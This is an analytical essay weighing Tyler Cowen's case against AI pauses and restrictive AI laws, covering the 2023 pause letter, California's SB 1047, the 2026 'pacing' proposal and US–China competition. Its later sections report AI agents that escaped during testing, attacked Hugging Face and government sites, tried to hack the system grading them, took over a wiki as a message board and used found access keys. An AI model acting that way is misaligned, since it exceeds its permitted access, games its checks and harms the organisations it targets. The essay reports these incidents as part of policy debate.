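# Tyler Cowen's case against AI pauses and restrictive AI laws, and for American leadership over China

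## Cowen's starting point: nobody can foresee what AI will do, and standing still is not an option

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who has argued since early 2023 that the United States should neither pause the development of artificial intelligence nor restrict it heavily, and should keep its lead over China. He holds a chair at George Mason University in Virginia and writes the economics blog *Marginal Revolution* with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. He was a Bloomberg columnist when he first took up AI policy, and later wrote for The Free Press, an online newspaper. The physician Eric Topol, introducing him on a podcast, said he had written 17 books and that he founded and directs Emergent Ventures, a philanthropic fund.

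### The pause letter

In March 2023, a few months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, responded with an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Other AI research could continue. The institute also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research,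 among other measures.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Both signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. By 5 May there were 27,565, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 31,810. (The early list was unreliable: the letter leaked before its release date and people added false names.)

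A principle in the letter's second paragraph matters more to Cowen's argument than the six-month pause. The signatories wanted powerful AI systems built only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. If Cowen is right that people can know very little about a transformative technology in advance, nobody could ever meet that condition.

### The essay of March 2023

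Cowen set out his view on *Marginal Revolution* on 27 March 2023, in an essay called "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history". Existential risk here means the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. The essay does not mention the pause letter, which he discussed separately.

Cowen began by arguing that, for as long as nearly all his American readers could remember, the United States had dominated much of the world and kept its people fairly safe, and technology had not changed radically. He wrote that they had lived in a bubble "outside of history". He thought AI would end the technological calm whatever anyone did, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance too. He expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad by a considerable margin, but granted that the absolute amount of bad disruption would be high.

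The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) praised the essay the next day but rejected this premise, because he thought radical technological change had been going on for over a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who answered Cowen paragraph by paragraph, objected on similar grounds. He had grown up with rotary telephones and now spent his working day online, and in March 2020 he had watched the pandemic upend ordinary life within weeks. The correction seems fair, but it does little to weaken Cowen's argument, since the coming years could still be turbulent even if the past was less calm than he claimed.

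Cowen argues that nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what the printing press would lead to, and that the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he connects it with Europe's wars of religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He concludes that no one is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of such technologies, though people can predict the short-term effects imperfectly.

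The analogy is good evidence that forecasters miss the details, but weaker evidence that radical technologies turn out well, because the people who judge them favourably are the ones who survived. Mowshowitz also doubted that the broad outlines were so hard to foresee. Someone watching the first fires might have guessed, without knowing any details, that humans would spread, master more of nature and displace other animals. That guess would have been correct, and the outcome was bad for the other animals.

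Because forecasting fails, Cowen responds to predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He declines to argue with the pessimists on their own terms because destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is easy to tell ("boom!"), while hardly anyone can describe how a working future would fit together. People who reason about the far future from a blank slate will therefore grow gloomier the longer they go on, whether or not events justify it. At some point, he writes, one's inner Hayekian or Popperian has to step in, referring to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no single mind can gather the knowledge spread through a society, and the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that anyone can predict the course of history. Cowen is particularly impatient with many-step arguments built on concepts from LessWrong,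 the forum where much of the case for AI doom took shape.

Cowen still supports safety research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. He sees it as the kind of improvement people make to any technology, so funding it doesn't require believing any particular forecast.

### What uncertainty does to the odds

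Scott Alexander, another widely read blogger, gave the best-known reply in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. In his example, if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring.

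Alexander considered two arguments Cowen might be making and found fault with both. The first is that AI is unlikely to kill everyone because none of the about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has. But one could instead count the dozen or so times a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human ancestor and, by Alexander's account, wiped it out. Counting inventions puts the risk near zero, counting species puts it near 100 per cent, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer inventions. The second argument is that extinction is only one of very many possibilities. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated risk by thinking up more harmless endings for the starship story.

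The flaw in this argument is that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large risk. If we divide the future into a hundred specific scenarios, each with a 1 per cent chance, every one is a distant possibility in Cowen's sense. If humans keep control of their future in 95 of them, the existential risk is 5 per cent. If they keep it in 40, the risk is 60 per cent. Cowen's premise is equally true in both cases, because it concerns the likelihood of each individual scenario, while the risk depends on how many of them end badly.

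Alexander's own rule for ignorance is not much better. He holds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. But if the outcomes are sorted into extinction, stagnation and flourishing, the same ignorance gives each a third, so neither side can get a probability from ignorance alone. Alexander does at least give a figure, a 33 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. He complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean that, or 5 to 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. Cowen has not replied with a figure in the published exchange. In an interview with the magazine *The Point*, excerpted in the Stanford blog post *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had never been convinced that AI would "rise up and destroy the world".

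So the dispute depends on AI itself, not on the history of printing, and here Mowshowitz is more useful than Alexander. He shares most of Cowen's enthusiasm for new technology, including GPT-4, but he worries about systems that are smarter and faster than people and that anyone can copy. He argues that somebody will give them ambitious goals, that taking control of events helps with nearly any such goal, and that few of the futures these systems might then bring about would have much room for humans. On this view, a good outcome requires particular things to go right, while bad outcomes could come about in many ways. Cowen assumes roughly the reverse, and this is their central disagreement.

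Each step of Mowshowitz's argument can be disputed. One of his readers pointed out, for example, that dolphins are cleverer than shrimp and have not exterminated them. But the argument is short, so Cowen's suspicion of nine-part chains of reasoning does not apply to it. Another commenter observed that an engineer can foresee that a reactor design may melt down without foreseeing the social history of nuclear power. Cowen's examples all concern social history. Whether developers can control a system they are about to build looks more like the engineer's question, and it falls within the short term, which Cowen exempts from his claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do.

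Cowen's position shifted somewhat that May, when he discussed AI with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about AI must make a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. In the interview he said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. Climate science and the study of COVID have models that others can test against data, but he had found none for AI risk despite some twenty years of discussion.

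This argument is better than the one in the essay because opponents can answer it, but the two are hard to reconcile. If no one can foresee these futures, a model of them would be worthless, yet asking for one implies that evidence could change his conclusion. Cowen has kept to the later argument. In Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025), a listener lamented that he and Mowshowitz talk past each other, and Cowen answered that the burden of proof lies with those who are worried. He said they should submit their arguments to peer review and that, as far as he could tell, they still refused. He had offered to referee papers for free and was still waiting for someone to accept. He added that market prices do not reflect their predictions and that most expert forecasters do not agree with them either.

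Cowen's charge of refusal goes too far. The footnotes to the pause letter already list peer-reviewed work, including a 2022 article in *AI Magazine* on how advanced artificial agents might interfere with the rewards meant to guide them. Economists have begun writing models too. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, sets out scenarios of existential risk and growth. Still, most of the argument has taken place in blogs and forums, and Cowen is right that this is a poor way to find out which objections succeed. His appeal to markets is weaker, because an investor could not collect on a bet that humanity ends, although widespread fear of it ought to affect how much people save and borrow.

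### The plane that may not land

Cowen imagines a reader objecting that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land safely. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the old period of calm is ending anyway, and probably soon. The remaining question for him is "do we at least get something for our trouble?" He thinks people get a great deal from AI. It makes intelligence cheap and widely available, may help against other existential risks, and may prolong American power. He adds that a civilisation that turned away from more intelligence might not last long anyway.

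Cowen's point that standing still is not an option answers anyone who hopes to keep the world of 2022, but it is a much weaker argument against a delay. Someone who must fly eventually still has reason to care which plane it is and who has inspected it. Mowshowitz replied similarly that if everyone had to board some day, he would go and work on aircraft safety. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for a six-month pause and had said that AI development in general should continue, so the argument against stasis does not address their demand.

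Cowen also conflates two kinds of uncertainty. Without AI, he expects wars, upheavals and a weaker United States, but that is no reason to accept an added chance of extinction unless AI lowers the total risk. It might do so by reducing other existential risks, which deserve more than the single sentence he gives them. Suppose, for illustration, that these other risks amount to 0.1 per cent a year and that advanced AI would remove them entirely. Waiting six months would then lower the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points. A pause that cut the risk from AI by more than that would be worth having on this count, leaving aside the half-year delay to cures and growth. A twenty-year delay would lower the chance of survival by about 2 points, and the case for it is much less clear. To reject even the short pause, Cowen has to show that it would achieve almost nothing or do harm of its own,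 and for that he relies on his doubts about regulators and on the rivalry with China.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, gave another answer to the objection, one that Cowen did not use. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, he pointed out that aircraft were dangerous at first, and that people made flying safe by fixing problems as they came up, without a regulator telling Orville Wright how to set his flaps. This seems a reasonable way to deal with fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. It worked in aviation because each crash killed only the people on one aircraft, and everybody else could learn from it. But if the pessimists are right about the worst case, an AI disaster would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it.

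Cochrane was attacking "We Must Act Now", a statement that Cowen had signed. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others organised it in July 2026 to call for the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI towards complementing humans. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that Cowen signed alongside 16 Nobel laureates, and that Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, signed this too. Cochrane complained that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", which is very nearly Cowen's own argument of 2023. Cowen evidently does not think ignorance is a reason to build no institutions. But the organisers kept the wording vague, and the statement does not commit him to a particular law or to a delay.

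## Against the pause letter and against restrictive AI laws

Twelve days after the date of the pause letter, Cowen (2023) argued in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, a Bloomberg column, that even a short voluntary pause would do harm. He wrote that it would damage national security, politicise AI, hurt small firms and cause talented people to leave the leading companies, and that America's allies might build models of their own. He also objected that nobody had said how the pause would end, and he thought the delay would accomplish very little. Mowshowitz gave the fullest answer in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, which responds to the version of the case on Cowen's blog.

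Cowen expected that merely announcing a pause would attract regulators, Congress and perhaps investigations, and that politicians would then polarise the issue. Mowshowitz replied that nobody was asking for a law. By his count, at most four organisations could train anything stronger than GPT-4 within six months, and they only had to agree not to. But the letter also calls for a government moratorium if the companies don't act quickly, so Cowen could fairly judge it as a political proposal. AI became a political issue even without a pause. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described legislators begging the Speaker of the House in September 2026 to stay in session and act on AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders pushed to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems.

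Cowen's best question was what proof would allow work to resume. Without an answer, he wrote, the delay could go on indefinitely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, asked the letter's supporters much the same thing. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, replied that he would let work resume once a set of robust checks showed acceptably little existential risk. But he admitted that the letter sets a far harder test, confidence that a system's effects will be positive, which in practice is close to a ban. That concedes most of Cowen's point. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence proposes pausing when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete, but that doesn't answer Cowen's question about when a pause would end.

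(Halts do sometimes end. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Those were finished models, though, so the episode says little about a halt to training.)

The complaint about small firms is the weakest of the five. In *The game theory of an AI pause*, an excerpt on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen imagines a small company that is running an experiment but is not close to having a product. He thinks a six-month suspension would damage its prospects and entrench the incumbents, and that its AI might have helped cure cancer. But the letter applies only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the company could have kept working while the leaders paused. Other opponents made the opposite complaint, that a pause would make OpenAI lose its lead.

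His worry makes more sense when applied to laws, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. The dispute continues. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying his company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. Two newer state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply only to firms with annual revenue of $500 million or more, but Lawfare noted that startups doubt that the exemption spares them the burden.

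Cowen also worried about talent and allies. He asked what Israel or Japan might do if their most important ally stopped work, and feared that more countries would build GPT-like models, the outcome the letter's supporters hoped to avoid. Mowshowitz answered that training a frontier model is the easiest stage to control because it is slow and expensive and requires a lot of specialised hardware and expertise. He added that the labs could keep gathering data, refining GPT-4 and building products with it. If so, researchers would have had little reason to leave, and six months would hardly have been long enough for Japan to catch up. Both of Cowen's fears would be reasonable if a pause lasted several years.

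Cowen and Mowshowitz disagreed less about the benefits of a pause than it seemed. Mowshowitz agreed that six months would barely affect the pace of progress. He wanted the pause as practice, because labs that had cooperated once would find it easier to cooperate when the danger was real. Amodei has since sided with Cowen about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

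### The movement that died in May 2024

Thirteen months after the first column, Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as "the month that the AI safety movement died". The Irish Times ran the column as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*. He was more cautious in *The death of the AI safety movement?* on his blog, Marginal Revolution, where he wrote that safety work would continue in companies and in government, but that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement.

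Some of his evidence concerned the movement's influence, and his reading of the mood in 2024 was fair. A Senate working group under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had issued guidance that favoured federal support for AI research and treated the American lead as a matter of national security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released better models that spring, and competition was growing.

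The rest of his evidence, on whether the danger was real, is less convincing. He pointed out that stock markets were at record highs and that no leading scientists had published models in *Science* or *Nature* predicting that AI would end the world. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to spread the idea of existential risk, had written a more optimistic book, and his institute at Oxford had closed (for reasons Cowen said were unknown). Cowen also cited a model by Acemoglu in which AI adds only modestly to world output. But that forecast is reassuring because it assumes AI won't be very powerful, while the case for existential risk starts from the powerful AI that Cowen himself expects. He even wrote in the same paragraph that the model probably underestimates the upside.

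Cowen thought the biggest obstacle to AI was the hundreds of bills then before state legislatures. He wrote that such a rush of state laws had usually led to federal consolidation, with coordinated rules that were not too onerous. He wasn't sure a good federal law would result, but he thought the federal government was more interested in speeding AI up than in holding it back. He singled out only one state bill, a California bill that he described as requiring "pre-approval for advanced systems".

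### What SB 1047 required

That description is wrong. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and others of similar ability. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out certain dangerous capabilities. If so, it certified this to the state and went ahead. If not, it could still train the model, but first had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and follow official guidance, among other duties. No official had to approve the developer's judgement, and the version that the legislature passed that August didn't require anyone's approval either.

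Cowen may have meant a burden heavy enough to work like a permit. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had made that case in an email that Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. Ball objected that the bill would make developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that nobody could use a general-purpose tool for serious harm. He doubted that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple on those terms. He also thought the bill would make it almost impossible to publish a frontier model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, because a developer would have to be able to cut users off.

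Ball's examples overstate the bill's reach. He suggested that using GPT-4 to write a phishing email against a water treatment plant might count, but most phishing emails would fall far short of the bill's thresholds. The bill covered mass casualties from weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from crimes a model committed by itself, and threats of similar severity. The model also had to make the harm significantly easier to cause.

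Mowshowitz accused Ball of reading the bill in the most extreme way possible. He thought that at most three existing models met the definition, and that courts and agencies do not enforce laws to the letter. Ball defended himself in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He expected openly published models to catch up with GPT-4, so the law would soon apply to companies like Mistral, a French startup that he guessed had fewer than 50 employees. He also argued that a developer whose certificate turned out to be wrong risked four years in prison, though he granted that perjury usually requires a knowing falsehood. And if officials have discretion over enforcement, he argued, companies have to worry about who those officials will be. I find Ball more persuasive here, because expecting officials not to really enforce a criminal penalty is a poor defence of it.

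The bill was much milder by the time it passed. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* said that it did "remarkably little". The bill required a developer spending more than $100 million on training a model to notify the state and submit a safety plan. It also protected employees who raised safety concerns, and let the state sue a company that failed to take reasonable precautions if its AI then caused a catastrophe. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 32 to 1. OpenAI, Meta and most venture capitalists opposed it, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

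Aaronson had doubted the pause letter, so his support shows that someone can back an AI law without backing a pause. He thought the only sensible reason to oppose the law so fiercely was fear of a slippery slope, and replied that the same fear would rule out any AI law. Cowen and others wanted federal rules instead. Aaronson answered that everyone agreed in principle, but Congress was not going to act soon. He added that people who think current AI is harmless should be the last to object to a liability rule, because it costs them almost nothing unless harm occurs.

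His readers found a harder problem in how the bill treated retrained models. The original developer stayed responsible for versions that other people made, as long as the retraining cost no more than $10 million, and several commenters could not see how anyone could test for every such version in advance. Aaronson accepted that this might stop a company from publishing weights. If a day's retraining could turn a model into a guide to starting a pandemic, he wanted the law to stop its publication. Ball thought losing open models was the bill's worst effect, so no redrafting could have satisfied both men. Another commenter warned that companies would copy each other's safety plans to protect themselves in court, and would then all fail in the same way. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

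### Build, release and correct

Cowen's alternative to such laws was to "forge ahead". He thought companies should build AI systems, offer them to users and improve them as faults appear. He argued that people would deal with the problems case by case, as they had with the printing press and the computer.

The history of the car only partly supports Cowen. John Q (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, recalls that Britain abolished its speed limits in 1931. In 1934, when barely a tenth of households owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. Britain introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas in 1935, this time with police to enforce it, and deaths fell by more than a tenth in the first year. After decades of further measures, Britain now has fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year. The problem was corrected, but that took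 laws as well as better cars, and most of the people killed in the meantime were not driving.

In a Star Tribune column, Cowen accepted that progress has such costs and wrote that it sometimes feels "like working in the triage ward".

Economists have a more exact version of his argument. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, on the blog Streetwise Professor, Pirrong (2026) applies criteria that the law scholar Steven Shavell set out in 1984. Making companies pay for harm works better than advance rules when they understand the risks better than a regulator does, as AI labs plainly do. It works worse when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, because the company then has too little reason to prevent it. Pirrong concludes that the criteria favour liability on balance. That seems right for fraud or faulty code, but for the disasters that worry Mowshowitz, the limit on what a company can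 pay outweighs everything else.

The events of 2026 exposed a different gap in Cowen's remedy. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By Amodei's account, the agents went after targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to hack the system grading their work. Other agents attacked government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the companies had not yet released the models involved. There were therefore no users to report the faults. Correction also depends on someone disclosing what went wrong, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the June breach of an Australian health portal became known only later.

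These incidents also weaken the defence of light regulation in *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, posted on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2026. The post argues that AI companies already keep to implied safety standards because they know the security agencies would alert the president and Congress to anything alarming. But a company that wants to impress officials will take more care over its demonstrations and products than over testing, which is when the agents escaped in 2026. The post also implies that Congress is not up to the job, which leaves little hope for a good federal law.

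Cowen can fairly answer that nobody was hurt, that the damage was small, and that the labs learned a lot. Amodei says much the same when he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into alignment. Researchers could not have studied these failures in 2023, because no model was capable of them then.

### The labs ask to slow down

Amodei drew a different lesson, and on 12 September 2026 he called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced development so that safeguards can keep up. Within nine hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the idea. The public was already alarmed. *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon had resigned from a senior job at Anthropic a few days earlier because he thought self-improving AI might lead to human extinction.

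Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a more capable swarm with the motives of the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Frontier companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
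- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops, and that Altman promised to do the same. For the third step, Amodei thought a ban on uses such as making biological weapons was the most feasible option. He thought common tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

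Cowen therefore declared the safety movement over too soon. In 2024 he cited competition between the labs as a sign of its end, but two years later the heads of several of those labs were asking for restraint. It is unclear whether they will practise it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their request was a bid for "regulatory capture". President Trump resisted the plan, and the companies still have investors to satisfy.

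Pacing avoids some of Cowen's objections to the 2023 letter, because training continues and Amodei can say what he would do with the time. But companies must take "adequate" time over safety, and someone has to decide what is adequate, so Cowen's question about proof still applies. His complaint about incumbents is also stronger against pacing than it was against the letter, because the leading companies would agree among themselves how fast to go, and Amodei says they could do so without giving up commercial advantage.

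Cowen returned to regulation on 22 October, when he argued, as EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reported, that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because so much of the American economy ends up with too many rules. Overregulation, he wrote, "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger". This argument works for costs that build up slowly and can offset one another, but not for an early disaster, which stricter rules thirty years later would not undo. Rules also don't always accumulate. Britain stopped requiring someone to walk ahead of road vehicles with a red flag in 1878, long before it abolished speed limits, and tightened the law again only when deaths rose.

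### The market test

In 2026 Cowen also challenged people worried about AI to name investments that follow from their view. He argued that if they really foresee disaster, they ought to be able to profit from it. This builds on his 2024 remark that one would not expect record share prices if the end were near.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that people worried about AI have mostly given him investment advice to buy. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off, and to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, which would have paid off too. They believe that AI will transform the world and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters far more to an investor.

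Suppose an investor gives AI a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and an 80 per cent chance of tripling the value of AI companies. Her holdings won't matter if everyone dies, so she plans for the other 80 per cent and buys AI shares. An investor who sees no danger buys the same shares, so their purchases don't show whether they think AI is dangerous. Interest rates don't show this either, because people who expect to die soon and people who expect to be rich both have less reason to save, which pushes rates up.

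Yglesias admits that it is "a little embarrassing" for the worriers to be so hard to tell apart from the optimists. Cowen's challenge does have force against predictions of smaller disasters, because investors would survive them and could collect on their bets. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone who thinks that likely could bet against the companies most exposed to it and would have a good idea by September 2027 of whether the bet was sound.

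## Keeping ahead of China

Unlike most of Cowen's objections to a pause, his argument about China depends on another country building AI. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner recalls Cowen complaining that two of his critics, Alexander and Mowshowitz, had failed to address it. Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference in 2023 and later worked on alignment at OpenAI, took up the argument himself.

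Cowen (2023) made the argument in a few sentences of his March essay, and he added to it in the May 2024 column that The Irish Times ran. Assembled from the two texts, it has five premises:

1. The United States leads in AI.
2. AI could extend American dominance "just a bit more", which Cowen considers critically important.
3. If the United States waits, China will gain ground, and the world may get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.
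4. No agreement can make China wait too. Countries cannot even revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.
5. It is better to face the risks of American AI than to face Chinese AI with no American counterweight.

Cowen credited American lawmakers with understanding why he preferred American risks to Chinese ones. He thought they had learned this from the early history of Covid, when the Chinese government behaved recklessly and hid what it knew.

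Aschenbrenner defends American dominance, though the essay does not. He grew up in Berlin, with one parent from each side of the Wall, and he points out that the free world only narrowly defeated totalitarian powers twice in the last century. He argues that if AI speeds up all other research, whoever leads in AI may be able to dominate the world. A reader less enthusiastic about American power can still accept most of Cowen's argument, because it assumes only that Chinese dominance would be worse.

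### A short lead in models, a long one in chips

The United States still leads China in AI, but the lead is short. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes American models as clearly ahead on benchmarks from mathematics to long tasks that a model carries out by itself. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched OpenAI's o1, as the scholars Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib noted. OpenAI had first shown o1 only four months earlier.

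In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States leads China in AI research by a few months. He thinks the more important lead is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China and is years ahead. The United States also leads in spending. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

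This matters for Cowen's argument because a country gets economic and military power from AI by running it, which takes chips. Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research, the United States could match that effort and have about 17 times as much left for everything else. (If China has 1 unit and the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research, they have 0.5 and 8.5 left.) Even if four American labs each matched the entire Chinese effort, the United States would have 14 times as much left. A pause in training would therefore use up some of the American lead in models but leave most of this capacity in place.

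One could object that research speed will matter most once AI helps to build its successors. Parrack replies that computing power also speeds up research, though with diminishing returns. He estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. An American lab could then give up a good deal of computing power and still keep pace with its Chinese counterpart. This supports running research below full speed, as Amodei proposes, but not stopping it altogether.

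It also assumes that China stays short of chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. But he was defending the government's own export curbs. Days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened those curbs, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. If Chinese firms can still get many advanced chips or rent them abroad, Cowen's worry about delay becomes much more serious.

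### What six months would cost

A pause shrinks the leader's lead by less if the follower has been advancing partly by copying the leader. Suppose, in an example that is not Cowen's, that the leader is 8 months ahead, both countries normally move at the same speed, and the leader stops for 6 months. If the follower advances independently, it makes 6 months of progress and the lead shrinks to 2 months. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and the pause leaves it nothing new to copy, it makes only 3 months of progress and the lead shrinks to 5 months.

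The 5-month figure is the favourable end of the range for the leader, because it is calculated as if copying stops on the day the leader pauses. But the follower would still have 8 months' worth of the leader's existing work to learn from. If the gains from copying fade gradually, in proportion to the remaining gap, the lead ends up at about 3 months. A shorter initial lead, closer to Parrack's "few months", makes all the results worse for the leader.

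| How the follower advances | Lead after the pause, starting from 8 months | Lead after the pause, starting from 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 months | Follower is 2 months ahead |
| Half by copying, which stops at once | 5 months | 1 month |
| Half by copying, which fades as the gap closes | About 3 months | About level |

Which of these cases holds depends on how large America's lead is, how much of China's progress comes from copying, and whether American companies can stop the copying of models they have already built.

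The evidence on copying is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from copying. It mostly concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that distillation has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

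The documents show that distillation is common, but not how far behind China would be without it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and called distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily leaves developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

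If the American official is right, China depends on copying and would slow down if America did, so Cowen's argument against delay is weaker than it looks. Developing AI faster would also do little to widen America's lead. Parrack calls that lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can close most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or learning the labs' methods. He would use a slower pace to secure the labs, which are not on track to withstand attacks by a hostile state. If the two people who disputed the official are right, a long unilateral pause would do about as much harm as Cowen feared.

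Aschenbrenner expected labs to spend a six-month pause preparing their computers and algorithms for a bigger training run afterwards, so the real slowdown would be much shorter than six months. He meant this as a criticism of the pause, and it is a fair one. But to the extent that labs can catch up afterwards, they also lose less ground to China. Cowen's objection that a pause would achieve very little therefore somewhat weakens his objection that it would harm national security.

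### Whose AI is safer

Cowen does not explain what he means by a "more Chinese" alignment problem, but two readings are plausible. He may mean AI that reliably serves the Chinese Communist Party. In that case engineers have solved the alignment problem, and the danger lies in who controls the AI. An American lead helps with this because it gives other countries the means to resist. Or he may mean AI that is more likely to escape control because its developers are careless and secretive. His remark about Covid suggests this second reading.

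An American lead is much less useful against carelessness. In early 2020 the United States had better biomedical research than China. That research produced vaccines within a year, but it did not keep the virus out. Other countries lacked prompt and honest information at the start. The lesson of Covid might be to build strong defences and to get China to report accidents early, which is a form of the cooperation that Cowen had ruled out.

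American companies have not always been careful either. According to Parrack, the attack on Hugging Face was one of a series. OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a New South Wales government parks app. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Nobody outside China can say whether Chinese labs have done better or worse, and it counts in OpenAI's favour that the public knows this much. But Cowen's preference for American risks is harder to defend now that the risks are no longer hypothetical.

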